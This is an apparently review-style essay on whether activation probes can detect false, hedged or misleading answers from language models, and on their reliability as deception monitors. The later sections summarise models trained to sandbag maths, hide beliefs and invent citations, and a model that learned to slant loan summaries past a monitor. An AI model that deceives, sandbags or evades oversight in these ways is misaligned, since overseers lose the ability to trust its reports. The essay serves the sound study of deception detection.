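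When a dispute is about standards, the researcher can write the standards into the claim. "Cameron is an effective prime minister" could become "Cameron passed most of the laws he promised" or "Cameron kept his party united". The researcher then applies the probe to the original claim and each specific version. If the original claim's score changes when the prompt gives a different record on passing laws, but not when it gives a different record on party unity, the model's interpretation of the claim probably rests on the first standard. The experiment would not settle whether that is the right standard for judging a prime minister.

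## Answers that mix true and false parts

A chatbot's answer usually makes several claims, and one can be false while the rest are true. A probe can score the activation at each token of the answer, so a single verdict requires a rule for combining the scores. That rule determines how much one false claim affects the verdict.

### Turning many scores into one

The most common rule for scoring a whole text uses only the last token's score. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad dispute the assumption behind this rule, that the activation at the last token represents the whole text. Other rules take the mean, maximum or minimum of all the token scores.

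Suppose, for simplicity, that a truth probe gives each claim one score, where 1 means true. Answer A makes nine true claims that score 0.95 each and one false claim that scores 0.05. Answer B makes five unhedged true claims that score 0.95 each and five honestly hedged claims that score 0.5 each.

| Rule | A: nine true, one false | B: five plain, five hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Last claim only | 0.05 or 0.95, depending on order | 0.5 or 0.95, depending on order |
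| Mean | 0.86 | 0.725 |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.032 | 0.024 |

The mean ranks answer A, which contains a falsehood, above answer B, which admits uncertainty. It also lets a writer hide a false claim among true ones, because one falsehood among a hundred claims lowers the mean only from 0.95 to 0.94. Averaging the activations before applying the probe doesn't help. For a linear probe, this is the same as averaging the raw scores, and after the logistic function A still scores higher (0.91) than B (0.81).

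Multiplying the scores gives the probability that every claim is true, if the claims are independent and the scores are real probabilities. This rule also puts B last. Without their hedges, B's claims are less likely to all be correct than A's, but B never asserted five of them outright. The fault comes from treating a hedged claim as a doubtful plain one, which no pooling rule can correct.

The minimum score ranks the two answers correctly, but one mistakenly low score can determine the result. If the probe wrongly gives 2 percent of true claims a very low score, an accurate answer with ten claims has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one. With fifty claims the chance is 64 percent, so long answers look worse than short ones. The maximum score hides the false claim. For a probe trained to detect falsehoods, high scores indicate falsehood, so the maximum and minimum swap roles.

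These rules correspond to different views of partial truth. A degree theorist who gives "A and B" the value of its less true part would choose the minimum. *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements* (2026) instead assigns 0.9 to a statement with nine true components and one false one. The theory requires the components to be distinct, consistent, independent and equally relevant, and to be counted individually rather than in groups. If one sentence contains the nine true claims and another the false one, averaging by sentence would give 0.5. The components of real answers are rarely equally relevant. If a medical answer gives nine correct facts about a drug's history and the wrong dose, a score of 0.9 understates how serious the error is.

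A probe can also learn how much weight to give each token. The attention probe in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with weights that add up to 1. If such a probe gave the false claim in A half the weight, the combined score would fall to 0.5. Whether it does so depends on the training examples, and training on texts that are entirely true or entirely false does little to teach a probe to find a single false claim.

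### Pooling in experiments

Experiments disagree about the best rule, partly because they train their probes differently. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a direction fitted at the last token did worse in all six comparisons when the researchers applied it to every token and kept the maximum. On truthfulness, the AUROC fell by up to 0.10. The paper notes that this shows only that a last-token direction transfers poorly to other tokens. A direction trained on all the tokens might do better.

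*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) trained its classifiers with the pooling rule in place, and the maximum beat the mean in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. The average gains on four question-answering benchmarks were 1.5 to 2.1 points of AUROC. On longer texts, the lead ranged from zero to 0.024. The network takes the maximum of each learned feature separately and then combines the features, rather than picking the token with the highest truth score, so it can preserve a signal that appears at only one token.

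*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes using the average activation over a response did about as well as last-token probes on familiar data, and better when the subject or format changed. Probes using a randomly chosen token were about as robust as last-token probes, which is some evidence against the view that the last token has a special role as a summary.

In some designs, averaging activations over a claim's tokens adds nothing. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compares two versions of each claim by subtracting one version's activations from the other's. The averaged difference pointed in almost the same direction as the difference at the last token (cosine 0.99999) but was shorter by a factor equal to the number of tokens. This is expected if the versions differ only at the end, because the earlier activations are identical and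 cancel out. Averaging therefore gives long claims smaller differences than short ones, for a reason unrelated to truth. Using the last token alone raised AUROC by 0.022 for mean-difference probes and left it unchanged for logistic regression.

### Conjunctions, disjunctions and negations

The simplest partly true text is a sentence such as "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Spain". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained four kinds of probe on single statements about animals, cities, chemical elements, inventors, scientific facts and Spanish words, then tested them on pairs of such statements joined with "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, all four kinds generalized to both types of pair, and for animals, elements and Spanish words they did better on "and" pairs than on "or" pairs.

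Success here meant an AUROC above 0.5, which is a low bar. A probe that ignored the first half of every sentence and judged the second half perfectly would still have an AUROC of 0.79 if the conjunctions had the same mixture of true and false halves as those of Marks and Tegmark. About 41 percent of the false conjunctions would have a true second half, so the probe would give them the same score as the true ones.

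Probes trained on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones for none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The paper concludes that weaker models represent truth inconsistently, and that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann reported were due to the model, not the probe. Haller and colleagues' success with new probes is consistent with this, since a model can represent truth along different directions for affirmative and negated statements.

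These results don't show whether a conjunction with one false half gets a low score or a middling one, because AUROC measures only ranking. A probe that averaged the truth of the two halves and ignored the word between them would still rank true conjunctions above half-false ones.

| True halves | Averaging probe | Correct value for "and" | Correct value for "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
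| One | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

True conjunctions score 1 and false ones at most 0.5. True disjunctions score at least 0.5 and false ones 0. The probe therefore gets an AUROC of 1 on both tests without distinguishing "and" from "or". A better test would mix the two, so that the probe would have to score "Paris is in France or Dortmund is in Spain" above the same sentence with "and". It would also report the average scores of conjunctions with two, one and no true halves.

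Poulis and colleagues trained probes directly on conjunctions, and the probes became almost perfect in the early to middle layers. The activations therefore distinguish conjunctions with two true halves from the rest. But the training labels mark half-false conjunctions as false, so low scores for them would result from the labels.

Plural sentences can be partly true without an "and". If two of four children are wet, "The children are wet" and "The children are not wet" both sound wrong. *Neither True nor False* (2026) asked models to judge such sentences as true, false or neither. With one prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct called both the sentence and its negation false 54 percent of the time, and both "neither" only 2 percent of the time. So the model tends to treat partial truth as falsehood, at least in its answers.

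In a longer text, the activations at the last token may reflect only whether the last claim is true. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* placed five answered exam questions before the one being tested. The probes did about equally well whether all five earlier answers were right or the last three were wrong, so they apparently responded to the final answer, with the others serving only as context. This is useful for scoring one claim at a time, but it means that a last-token probe could miss a false claim in the middle of an answer. The study tested only short answers and left longer ones for later work.

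### Censored models and graded ratings

Answers to open questions can be partly true to varying degrees. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, collected such answers from Chinese models trained to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts. They asked 90 questions on 12 topics, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong. To check the answers, they extracted more than 1,500 facts from answers by an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, keeping only facts that appeared in at least three of its 20 answers to a question and that a second model judged correct.

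Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated each answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness and recorded whether it mentioned, omitted or contradicted each fact. Without any attempt to make it more honest, Qwen3-32B had an average rating of 43, mentioned 45 percent of the facts, and contradicted at least one fact in 37 percent of its answers. Qwen3-32B sometimes gave the correct facts when asked again, so lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain its errors and omissions.

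The probes were trained on 306 pairs of examples. In each pair, the user told the model to be accurate in one example and inaccurate in the other, and the model gave the same true reply in both. The probes therefore learned to detect an instruction to deceive rather than false statements.

To test them, Casademunt and colleagues split the graded ratings into two classes. An answer counted as truthful if it was rated above 50, mentioned more than half of the facts and contradicted none. It counted as untruthful if it was rated 50 or lower and mentioned at most half of the facts. They dropped everything else as ambiguous. The table gives the results in percent, with the accuracy of two models that were simply asked to judge the answers.

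| | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Untruthful answers the probe flagged | 85.7 | 68.7 |
| Truthful answers the probe flagged | 43.0 | 3.2 |
| Balanced accuracy: probe | 71.3 | 82.7 |
| Balanced accuracy: the censored model itself | 86.3 | 83.2 |
| Balanced accuracy: GPT-4.1-mini | 91.8 | 96.3 |

The probe for the smaller model did about as well as asking that model, with much less computation. The probe for the larger model flagged many truthful answers. Casademunt and colleagues had set the threshold so that only 1 percent of ordinary chat answers would exceed it, so the sensitive subjects themselves may have raised the scores. The probes also did poorly on answers to ten development questions, with AUROCs of about 0.55 for both models, so the better results on the test questions are less reassuring.

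The paper doesn't report whether the probe's scores correlated with the 0-to-100 ratings. The researchers tried other cutoffs, including one that kept every answer and divided them at 50, and reached similar conclusions. But even a perfect division at 50 would not show whether the probe separates an answer rated 40 from one rated 10. The researchers released the transcripts, so someone could calculate the rank correlation between ratings and probe scores.

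Such a correlation would be hard to interpret, because the rating combines errors with omissions. An answer can score between 25 and 50 either for making false claims or for leaving out several key facts, and a truth probe might respond only to the false claims. The score for a refusal also depends on the scale used. When the researchers selected their questions, they gave a refusal 50 points, halfway between false and accurate, but on the final scale an answer with almost no information belongs between 0 and 25.

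### Scoring claims one at a time

The main remedy is to score each claim separately and show the reader which ones look false. One way is to have a language model rewrite the answer as a list of short claims, then run each through the probed model. The activations then come from the model reading a rewritten claim rather than writing the original answer. Checking claims against outside sources can also take many searches, since a single sentence can contain dozens of claims and each requires several searches.

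In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) score the tokens of the original answer as the model produces them, which avoids rewriting it. They look for invented names, dates, citations and similar details. To get labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each detail in thousands of long answers and mark it as supported or not. Their probe gives every token a score, where high means invented, and each detail gets the highest score among its tokens.

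The training loss combines the two levels. One part compares each token's score with its label. The other uses only the highest score within each detail, which trains the probe to give at least one token a high score in an invented detail and none in a supported one. This suits phrases such as "born in 2002", where only the last digits may be wrong. Training begins with the first part and gradually shifts to the second.

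Obeso and colleagues compared linear probes with semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. They also tested probes with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable components to the model. The table gives the results for long answers to factual questions.

| Method | AUC, Llama-3.1-8B | AUC, Llama-3.3-70B | Invented details found in the 70B model at 10% false alarms |
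|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 65% |
| LoRA probe | 0.89 | 0.90 | 72% |

These are large improvements, but the false alarms add up in a long text. Suppose an answer contains 50 names and dates, five of them invented. Given its error rates, the linear probe would flag about three of the invented ones and four or five of the 45 correct ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. When the researchers made a model stop answering as soon as any token's score passed a threshold, reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

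Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long texts than probes trained on long texts. Probes trained on long texts lost less than 0.05 on short answers. A truth probe trained on single sentences may therefore do worse on the same claims inside an essay, even if it scores each claim separately. Probes usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 when applied to another model's text.

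The labels are not fully reliable. A human checker agreed with them in 42 of 50 cases. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 81 percent of them but also flagged 16 percent of the details they had not changed. The researchers also counted details with "insufficient information" as invented, so a detail that was true but obscure, or too vague to check, could get the same label as a false one.

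*FactSelfCheck* (2025) checks individual facts without using activations. It represents an answer as a graph of facts and compares it with other answers sampled from the same model. It matches leading sampling methods at finding false sentences and also shows which fact in a sentence is doubtful. In its experiments, this extra detail made errors easier to correct.

### What splitting misses

Some errors lie in a whole phrase rather than in a single name or date. "Elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" contains a real institution and a real year but may still be false of the person described. Obeso and colleagues' labelling process marked a longer phrase in such cases. Half of the marked phrases had five tokens or fewer, but one in ten had 13 or more. As phrases grow longer, they become claims with several parts, which again raises the question of how to combine those parts.

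Extracting a claim from a text can also change its meaning. Casademunt and colleagues' instructions for extracting facts give "The government maintained stability" as a bad example and "The Chinese government claimed to have maintained stability during June 1989 in Beijing" as a better one. The short version omits the date and place and states the government's claim as fact. Similarly, "The parcel probably arrived on Monday" can become "The parcel arrived on Monday", which makes a careful writer look wrong if the parcel came on Tuesday. Keeping the qualification avoids this, but then the probe has to score a hedged sentence.

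Earlier sentences also supply evidence. *FactSelfCheck* notes that whether a sentence is factual can depend on the sentences before it, and supporting premises raised probe scores in experiments by Schouten and colleagues. Leaving the claim in place preserves this support, but irrelevant or false text nearby can also affect the score. A researcher could score each claim both in place and on its own, then look more closely at those whose scores differ.

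A claim-level probe scores only the claims an answer makes, so it cannot detect omissions. Asked the same 90 questions, the much larger DeepSeek-R1 mentioned only 15 percent of the facts in an average answer. It contradicted a fact in 38 percent of its answers and refused in 16 percent, so roughly half of its answers did neither. Over ten attempts at each question, it never mentioned 49 percent of the facts. Casademunt and colleagues could detect these gaps because they had a list of expected facts. A claim-level probe has no such list, so an evasive answer made up of true generalities could score 0.95 on every claim.

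Misleading emphasis is harder still, because the important fact is present. A report on a bridge might spend nine sentences on its new paint and lighting and half a sentence on a crack in the main cable. Every claim is true, so the mean and minimum probe scores are both high, yet a hurried reader may conclude that the bridge is safe. Such a report is a half-truth whether or not its writer meant to mislead. A researcher could also probe the conclusion readers are likely to draw, "The bridge is safe to cross", but would first have to find out what readers actually conclude, for instance by asking a group of them. The conclusion may also depend on a vague word, such as "safe" in this example.

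## What this means for using probes as a safety signal

A truth probe that passes the misleading bridge report might fail an honest engineer's statement that "the cable may need replacing", if the probe gives hedged claims middling scores. The harm from these errors depends on what people use the probe for.

### What different uses require

An auditor might use a probe to find out what a model believes, such as whether it has a hidden goal. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) distinguishes two hopes for this kind of work. The strong hope is that detectors will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95 percent confidence. The weak hope is that a detector will be one of several auditing tools, useful even if it responds to general misbehaviour rather than to lying.

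The strong hope requires probes to give reliable readings on the claims an auditor cares about, and those claims are often vague. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct yes-or-no questions about itself. It answered yes to "Do you have a hidden objective?" and no to "Do you have a secret objective?", although nobody had deliberately given it either. They count the yes as a false confession and conclude that the model is poor at describing itself. But people could disagree about what counts as a hidden objective in a model whose training rewarded answers that people liked. An auditor would do better to ask something more specific, such as whether the model would give a worse answer because graders prefer it.

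A company might run a probe on every answer and send the ones the probe flags to a reviewer. It would not need to know how strongly the model believes each claim, but it would need a threshold that works across subjects and writing styles, which a high AUROC does not guarantee.

Developers could also use a probe's score to reward honest answers during training. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) mentions this among other applications. The probe would then have to keep ranking honest answers above dishonest ones as the model changed in response to it. This training may reward evasive wording as well as honesty.

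### Alarms on careful answers, silence on half-truths

Suppose a truth probe scores plain claims at 0.95 if the model treats them as true and 0.05 if it treats them as false, and scores honest hedged claims at 0.5. A monitor that flags any answer containing a claim below 0.6 would then flag "This drug may reduce the pain". Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would remove this false alarm and still catch plain lies. But if a model treats the bridge's cable as cracked and writes "The cable is probably sound", the hedge might raise the lie's score to 0.4, and the monitor would miss it. No threshold can separate the misleading bridge report from honest reports, because the claims in both score 0.95.

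Deception probes can also raise false alarms on honest answers, although they might seem better suited to half-truths than truth probes are. Both are classifiers trained on activations, but a deception probe's labels record whether the model is deceiving or following an instruction to deceive, rather than whether a statement is true. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model played a Boeing spokesperson, with instructions to highlight safety even if that meant omitting or downplaying information. When an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

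### What the errors do to the alarms

Suppose that, in tests on clear statements, a probe catches 90 percent of deceptions and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest answers. If a model then gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive, a probe with the same rates would correctly flag 90 deceptive answers and wrongly flag 198 honest ones. About 31 percent of its flags would be correct.

Now suppose that 30 percent of the honest answers are hedged and that the probe flags 20 percent of those. Suppose also that half of the deceptive answers are half-truths and that the probe catches only 40 percent of them.

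| Kind of answer | Number | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and plain | 6,930 | 2% | 139 |
| Honest and hedged | 2,970 | 20% | 594 |
| Deceptive and plainly false | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| Deceptive half-truths | 50 | 40% | 20 |

Now 65 of the 798 alarms, or 8 percent, are right. Most of the decline comes from the hedged answers, which alone would lower the share of correct alarms to 11 percent, while the half-truths alone would lower it to 25 percent. But the half-truths also raise missed deceptions from 10 to 35.

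Most of this would not show up in a test set with equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers. With the same error rates, the share of alarms that are correct would fall only from 98 to 90 percent, because there would be far fewer honest answers to set off false alarms. The overall false-alarm rate also depends on the subject. It is 7.4 percent in the example but would be 16.4 percent in a medical service where 80 percent of honest answers are hedged.

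Measuring how often a probe flags honest hedged answers does not take much data, but establishing which answers are honest is harder. Among 200 such answers, a probe that flags 20 percent would raise about 40 false alarms, and one that flags 2 percent would raise about 4.

### Why trustworthy labels are scarce

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack the labelled examples they need to test a deception detector. They focus mainly on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to give somebody a false belief to bring about some outcome. A half-truth can qualify, because this definition does not require a false statement. But applying the definition requires knowing what the model believes and wants.

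One difficulty is telling a strategy from a reflex. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden makes its owner wrongly believe it needs the toilet, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Researchers could test this by checking whether the dog changes its behaviour when the owner is clearly sceptical.

Smith and colleagues discuss a similarly ambiguous case. Developers trained a model to summarise loan applications, using rewards that favoured applicants of certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. Its summaries mislead through emphasis, and the monitor does not detect the bias. The model might have planned to hide its reasons, or it might just have picked up a habit of criticising some applicants more. Smith and colleagues think the habit is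 more likely, and they consider it unclear whether a detector for strategic deception should flag the summaries.

Role-play causes another problem. MASK, a set of tests that pressure models to lie, includes a prompt in which the model guards a secret facility and the president asks about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and expression, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. MASK would label the answer dishonest, although the model may not have been trying to mislead anybody.

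A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, but telling it to stop role-playing almost always ended the MASK personas. They conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, Gemini was sincerely mistaken when it called itself Qwen, and a researcher would be wrong to label that answer a lie because Gemini gives its real name elsewhere.

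Even a sincere belief can lack precise content. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who says they left their keycard at home. There may be no definite answer to whether this person believes it is in the bedroom, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface. Smith and colleagues treat beliefs as descriptions that help predict behaviour, and several descriptions can predict it equally well. On this view, a probe that gives a middling score to "The keycard is in the bedroom" has not necessarily missed a definite answer.

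### Detecting known falsehoods instead

Smith and colleagues also consider a detector for known falsehoods, which are statements a model makes but believes to be untrue. A truth probe is close to such a detector. Known falsehoods are presumably easier to produce for testing than strategic deceptions, and nobody has to establish what the model intended. Because a model must be able to state known falsehoods to deceive strategically, Smith and colleagues expect the detector to help with deception too, although it would miss more cases.

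The detector can miss half-truths, since a model can deceive without stating anything false. It might help to ask follow-up questions, such as asking the model that wrote the bridge report whether it knows of any serious defect, and apply the detector to the answers. A flat "no" would be a known falsehood, but "we have no confirmed reports of immediate danger" might be another half-truth. The reviewer also has to know what to ask.

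The labelling problems remain in a weaker form. Researchers have to separate lies from mistakes, which requires knowing what the model believes in that conversation. When the model writes fiction, they could count everything it writes as false, even when its character tells the truth. They could also count fiction as not false, which would put it closer to the third class of a three-way probe. Smith and colleagues conclude that the approach is promising but still requires evidence about beliefs.

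### How Liars' Bench defines a lie

Liars' Bench (Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) uses this broader target. It counts models as lying when they "generate statements they believe are false", according to EleutherAI, a research group that took part in a lie-detection contest in July 2026. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how this works in four of the benchmark's settings.

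| Setting | When a reply counts as a lie |
|---|---|
| Instructed deception | The prompt tells the model to deceive, and it misjudges a statement that it otherwise judges correctly |
| Harm pressure, knowledge report | A user states a harmful aim, and the model denies knowing something it knows |
| Harm pressure, choice | The model picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions |
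| Convincing game | The model claims the opposite of its established description of itself |

In each setting, a reply counts as a lie only if it conflicts with the model's other outputs or with information the model has. A misleading reply made up entirely of true claims therefore does not count as a lie. Natarajan and colleagues describe the collection as including strategic omission and evasion through irrelevant truths, but these four labelling rules do not test for either.

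EleutherAI objects that the definition leaves out the intention to be believed. In one reply labelled deceptive, the model says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg, which would mislead few readers. EleutherAI also warns that an agent working on a long task can deceive by leaving things out or distorting its reports without making any clearly false claim, and that current definitions and tests work poorly for such cases.

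The knowledge-report setting comes closer to the problem of careful answers, because "I don't know" is a lie only if the model knows the answer. To test whether other models could tell the difference, EleutherAI selected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it had got wrong every time, then attached the same "I don't know" reply to all of them. Three models acting as judges separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. They seem to have used their own knowledge to guess Gemma's, since one judge's ability to answer a question predicted the right label with an AUROC of about 0.82.

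This shortcut works for trivia because models tend to know the same facts. It would be less useful if a model said "I'm not sure this patient needs surgery", because the judge might be uncertain too. A probe could help here because the model's activations could supply information that its words do not. But to test the probe, researchers would need examples of sincere and insincere uncertainty about the same kind of question.

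### Models whose beliefs researchers have checked

Cooney and colleagues addressed the labelling problem by building 13 models with hidden behaviours, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. One was built to believe that its user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons about the user's gender and uses the feminine "allée". When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows, then denies knowing. Others deliberately get mathematics questions wrong in English or invent citations on AI safety.

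Cooney and colleagues kept only the replies in which the chain of thought clearly showed the belief. The models had learned from examples of such reasoning and might have been repeating it, so the researchers also tested some of them on new tasks where the belief mattered but the question did not mention it. The gender models acted on their belief in 60 percent of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78 percent for Qwen 3.6. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94 percent of new problems.

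Cooney and colleagues compared lies from these models with lies induced by prompts. They tested four detectors, and the table gives median results for three of them. The first, an instruction-pair probe, learns to tell whether the prompt asked for honesty or deception, and its scores are averaged over the tokens of an answer. The second, a Did-You-Lie probe, reads the activation where the model answers yes or no to a follow-up question about whether it lied. The third uses the probabilities of yes and no on 50 unrelated questions.

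| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction-pair probe still ranked lies above honest answers much better than chance, but its yes-or-no classifications were hardly better than guessing. Cooney and colleagues had set its threshold to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat answers, and in the new setting most scores presumably fell on one side of it. The same could happen with hedged answers if hedging shifts all scores up or down.

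Small choices in setting a threshold can greatly change how many lies a probe catches. When Cooney and colleagues repeated a study by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, they found that the original code had set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, although each answer's score was the average across its tokens. After they corrected this, the share of lies caught in a role-playing test fell from 96 to 73.2 percent.

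The fourth detector was another language model that read the whole conversation, including the chain of thought. It did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had selected lies that the chain of thought revealed, which favoured this detector. A model that kept its reasoning out of the text would be harder to catch. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors fall far short of the strong hope, but that the weak hope remains plausible. They used two closely related base models and did not train any model to evade the detectors.

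### Probes for particular kinds of deception

If different kinds of deception leave different traces, a probe trained for one kind may detect deception that a general probe misses. Natarajan and colleagues tested this with instruction-pair probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each training example pairs a system prompt telling the model how to behave with the beginning of a factual sentence, such as "The blue whale is the". The sentence stops before it becomes true or false, so the probe has to learn from the difference between the honest and dishonest instructions.

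They wrote pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for 16 kinds of deception, several of which do not require a false statement. For partial truth, the dishonest instruction is to share part of the truth while leaving out important details. For "trick", it is to mislead without lying by answering a related question instead. The pair for bluffing is also relevant to careful answers, because its honest instruction is to express uncertainty openly and its dishonest one is to sound certain.

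Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, while the choice of training facts explained only 2.5 percent. One set of training facts consisted of hedged and probabilistic sentences, but the researchers did not test the probes on those sentences, so the small effect of the training facts does not show that probes handle hedges well.

On ten collections of deceptive and honest answers, a general probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 specialised probes for each collection raised the average to 0.797, but this choice used the test results, so 0.797 is what a perfect choice would achieve. The largest gain was on a MASK collection about well-known facts, where the general probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, and a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

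Natarajan and colleagues also created a test for each kind of deception, so they knew in advance which probe should fit. The matching probe beat the general one in 12 of 16 tests and ranked in the top three in 8. The evasion probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on its test, but many other probes also did well on that test, so part of what the probes detect may be common to several kinds of deception.

These are among the few tests that include misleading answers without false statements. However, the researchers produced the deceptive answers by instructing the model to deceive, and they trained the probes on a similar contrast between honest and dishonest instructions. A probe could therefore score well by detecting traces of a dishonest instruction, even if it could not recognise a half-truth. A more demanding test would compare misleading and balanced reports written without any such instruction.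 For instance, researchers could reward a model for sales and then ask it about a product's faults.

### Which tests include graded or misleading answers

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, used a much broader definition of lying. They trained whole models, rather than probes, to classify answers as lies or honest. They had GPT-5 label the answers using rules that address both errors: half-truths, omissions, exaggeration and technically true but misleading information count as lies, while admitting uncertainty counts as honest.

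The data are less useful for statements that are partly true or matters of degree. Most of the situations involved a change of answer, a false denial of ability or a false explanation, and GPT-5 was also used to remove borderline cases. About 25 percent of the labels changed in that step. Hopkins and colleagues take this to mean that the line between deception and error is often unclear, which suggests that they removed some of the cases a graded test would need. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie that were in the training data, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on new kinds.

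| Test | Hedged or borderline answers | Misleading answers made of true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Liars' Bench, four settings above | Denials of knowledge, but no graded claims | Not counted as lies |
| Cooney and colleagues, prompted lies | Trivia with one right answer only | Not included |
| Cooney and colleagues, trained models | Not included as a separate group | Some models mislead in this way, but the test scores their denials |
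| Natarajan and colleagues, 16 matched tests | Open uncertainty is the honest behaviour in the bluffing test | Included, but produced by instruction |
| Hopkins and colleagues | Uncertainty counts as honest, borderline cases removed | Count as lies, but no setting is devoted to them |

None of these tests reports separate error rates for honest hedged answers and for half-truths, the two rates that changed the result in the invented example. Researchers could start with the models Cooney and colleagues trained. One subtly promotes itself over its competitors, and another avoids or reframes questions that might lead to animal suffering. Researchers could score these slanted answers as well as the models' later denials.

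Ambiguous questions can also lead to wrong labels in existing tests. Cooney and colleagues had a model check the multiple-choice questions behind the harm-pressure settings. It flagged 20 percent of them for a wrong official answer and 8 percent for having several correct or ambiguous answers. In one set of replies to these questions, the model disagreed with the official answer for 13 percent of the replies labelled honest and 34 percent of those labelled lies. Some of those "lies" may therefore have been defensible answers to badly written questions.

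### What laboratories report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model and its safety tests. According to the outside summary *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic analyzed the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split activations into many separate features that people can often name, such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4a* of the summary reports that features for concealment and manipulation were often active while the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of this.

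Concealment features could in principle react to a half-truth, since concealment does not require a false statement. They differ from a truth probe, which scores a particular claim. But an active concealment feature does not show that the model is concealing anything, because the same feature might respond to a story about a spy.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) examines whether the model reasons in its chain of thought about how graders will score it. This evidence comes from text rather than from a probe. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should consider the limits of its monitoring.

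The research organisation FAR.AI argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that laboratories should be more open about how they detect deception in training and in use. It would be useful if they also published error rates for hedged and misleading answers.

### The case for using probes anyway

The results on censored Chinese models showed that a probe can sometimes match the accuracy of questioning a model while using a fraction of the compute. A company could therefore run dozens of probes on every answer, including some that detect hedging or role-play and so indicate when the others are likely to be wrong. EleutherAI similarly suggests using small probes to select which detector should handle a suspicious answer.

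Activations can also add information that the text lacks. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors on the instructed-deception setting, varying the amount of data and the level of access to four models. With 3,000 examples but no activations, the average AUROC was 0.90. With only 100 examples and the activations from one layer, it was 0.92, and with 3,000 examples and activations it was 0.98. The advantage did not carry over well to other kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind used for training and 0.67 on new kinds, much as truth probes failed on sycophantic lying.

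Most alarms in the invented example are false, but they still help in deciding which answers to check. Reviewing the 798 flagged answers would uncover 65 deceptions, while reviewing 798 random answers would uncover about 8. If a second detector then confirmed 80 percent of the correct alarms and only 10 percent of the false ones, 125 alarms would remain, and 52 of them (42 percent) would be correct. This works only if the two detectors make different mistakes. If the second one also reacts to careful wording and confirms 40 percent of the alarms on honest hedged answers, the share of correct alarms falls to 17 percent.

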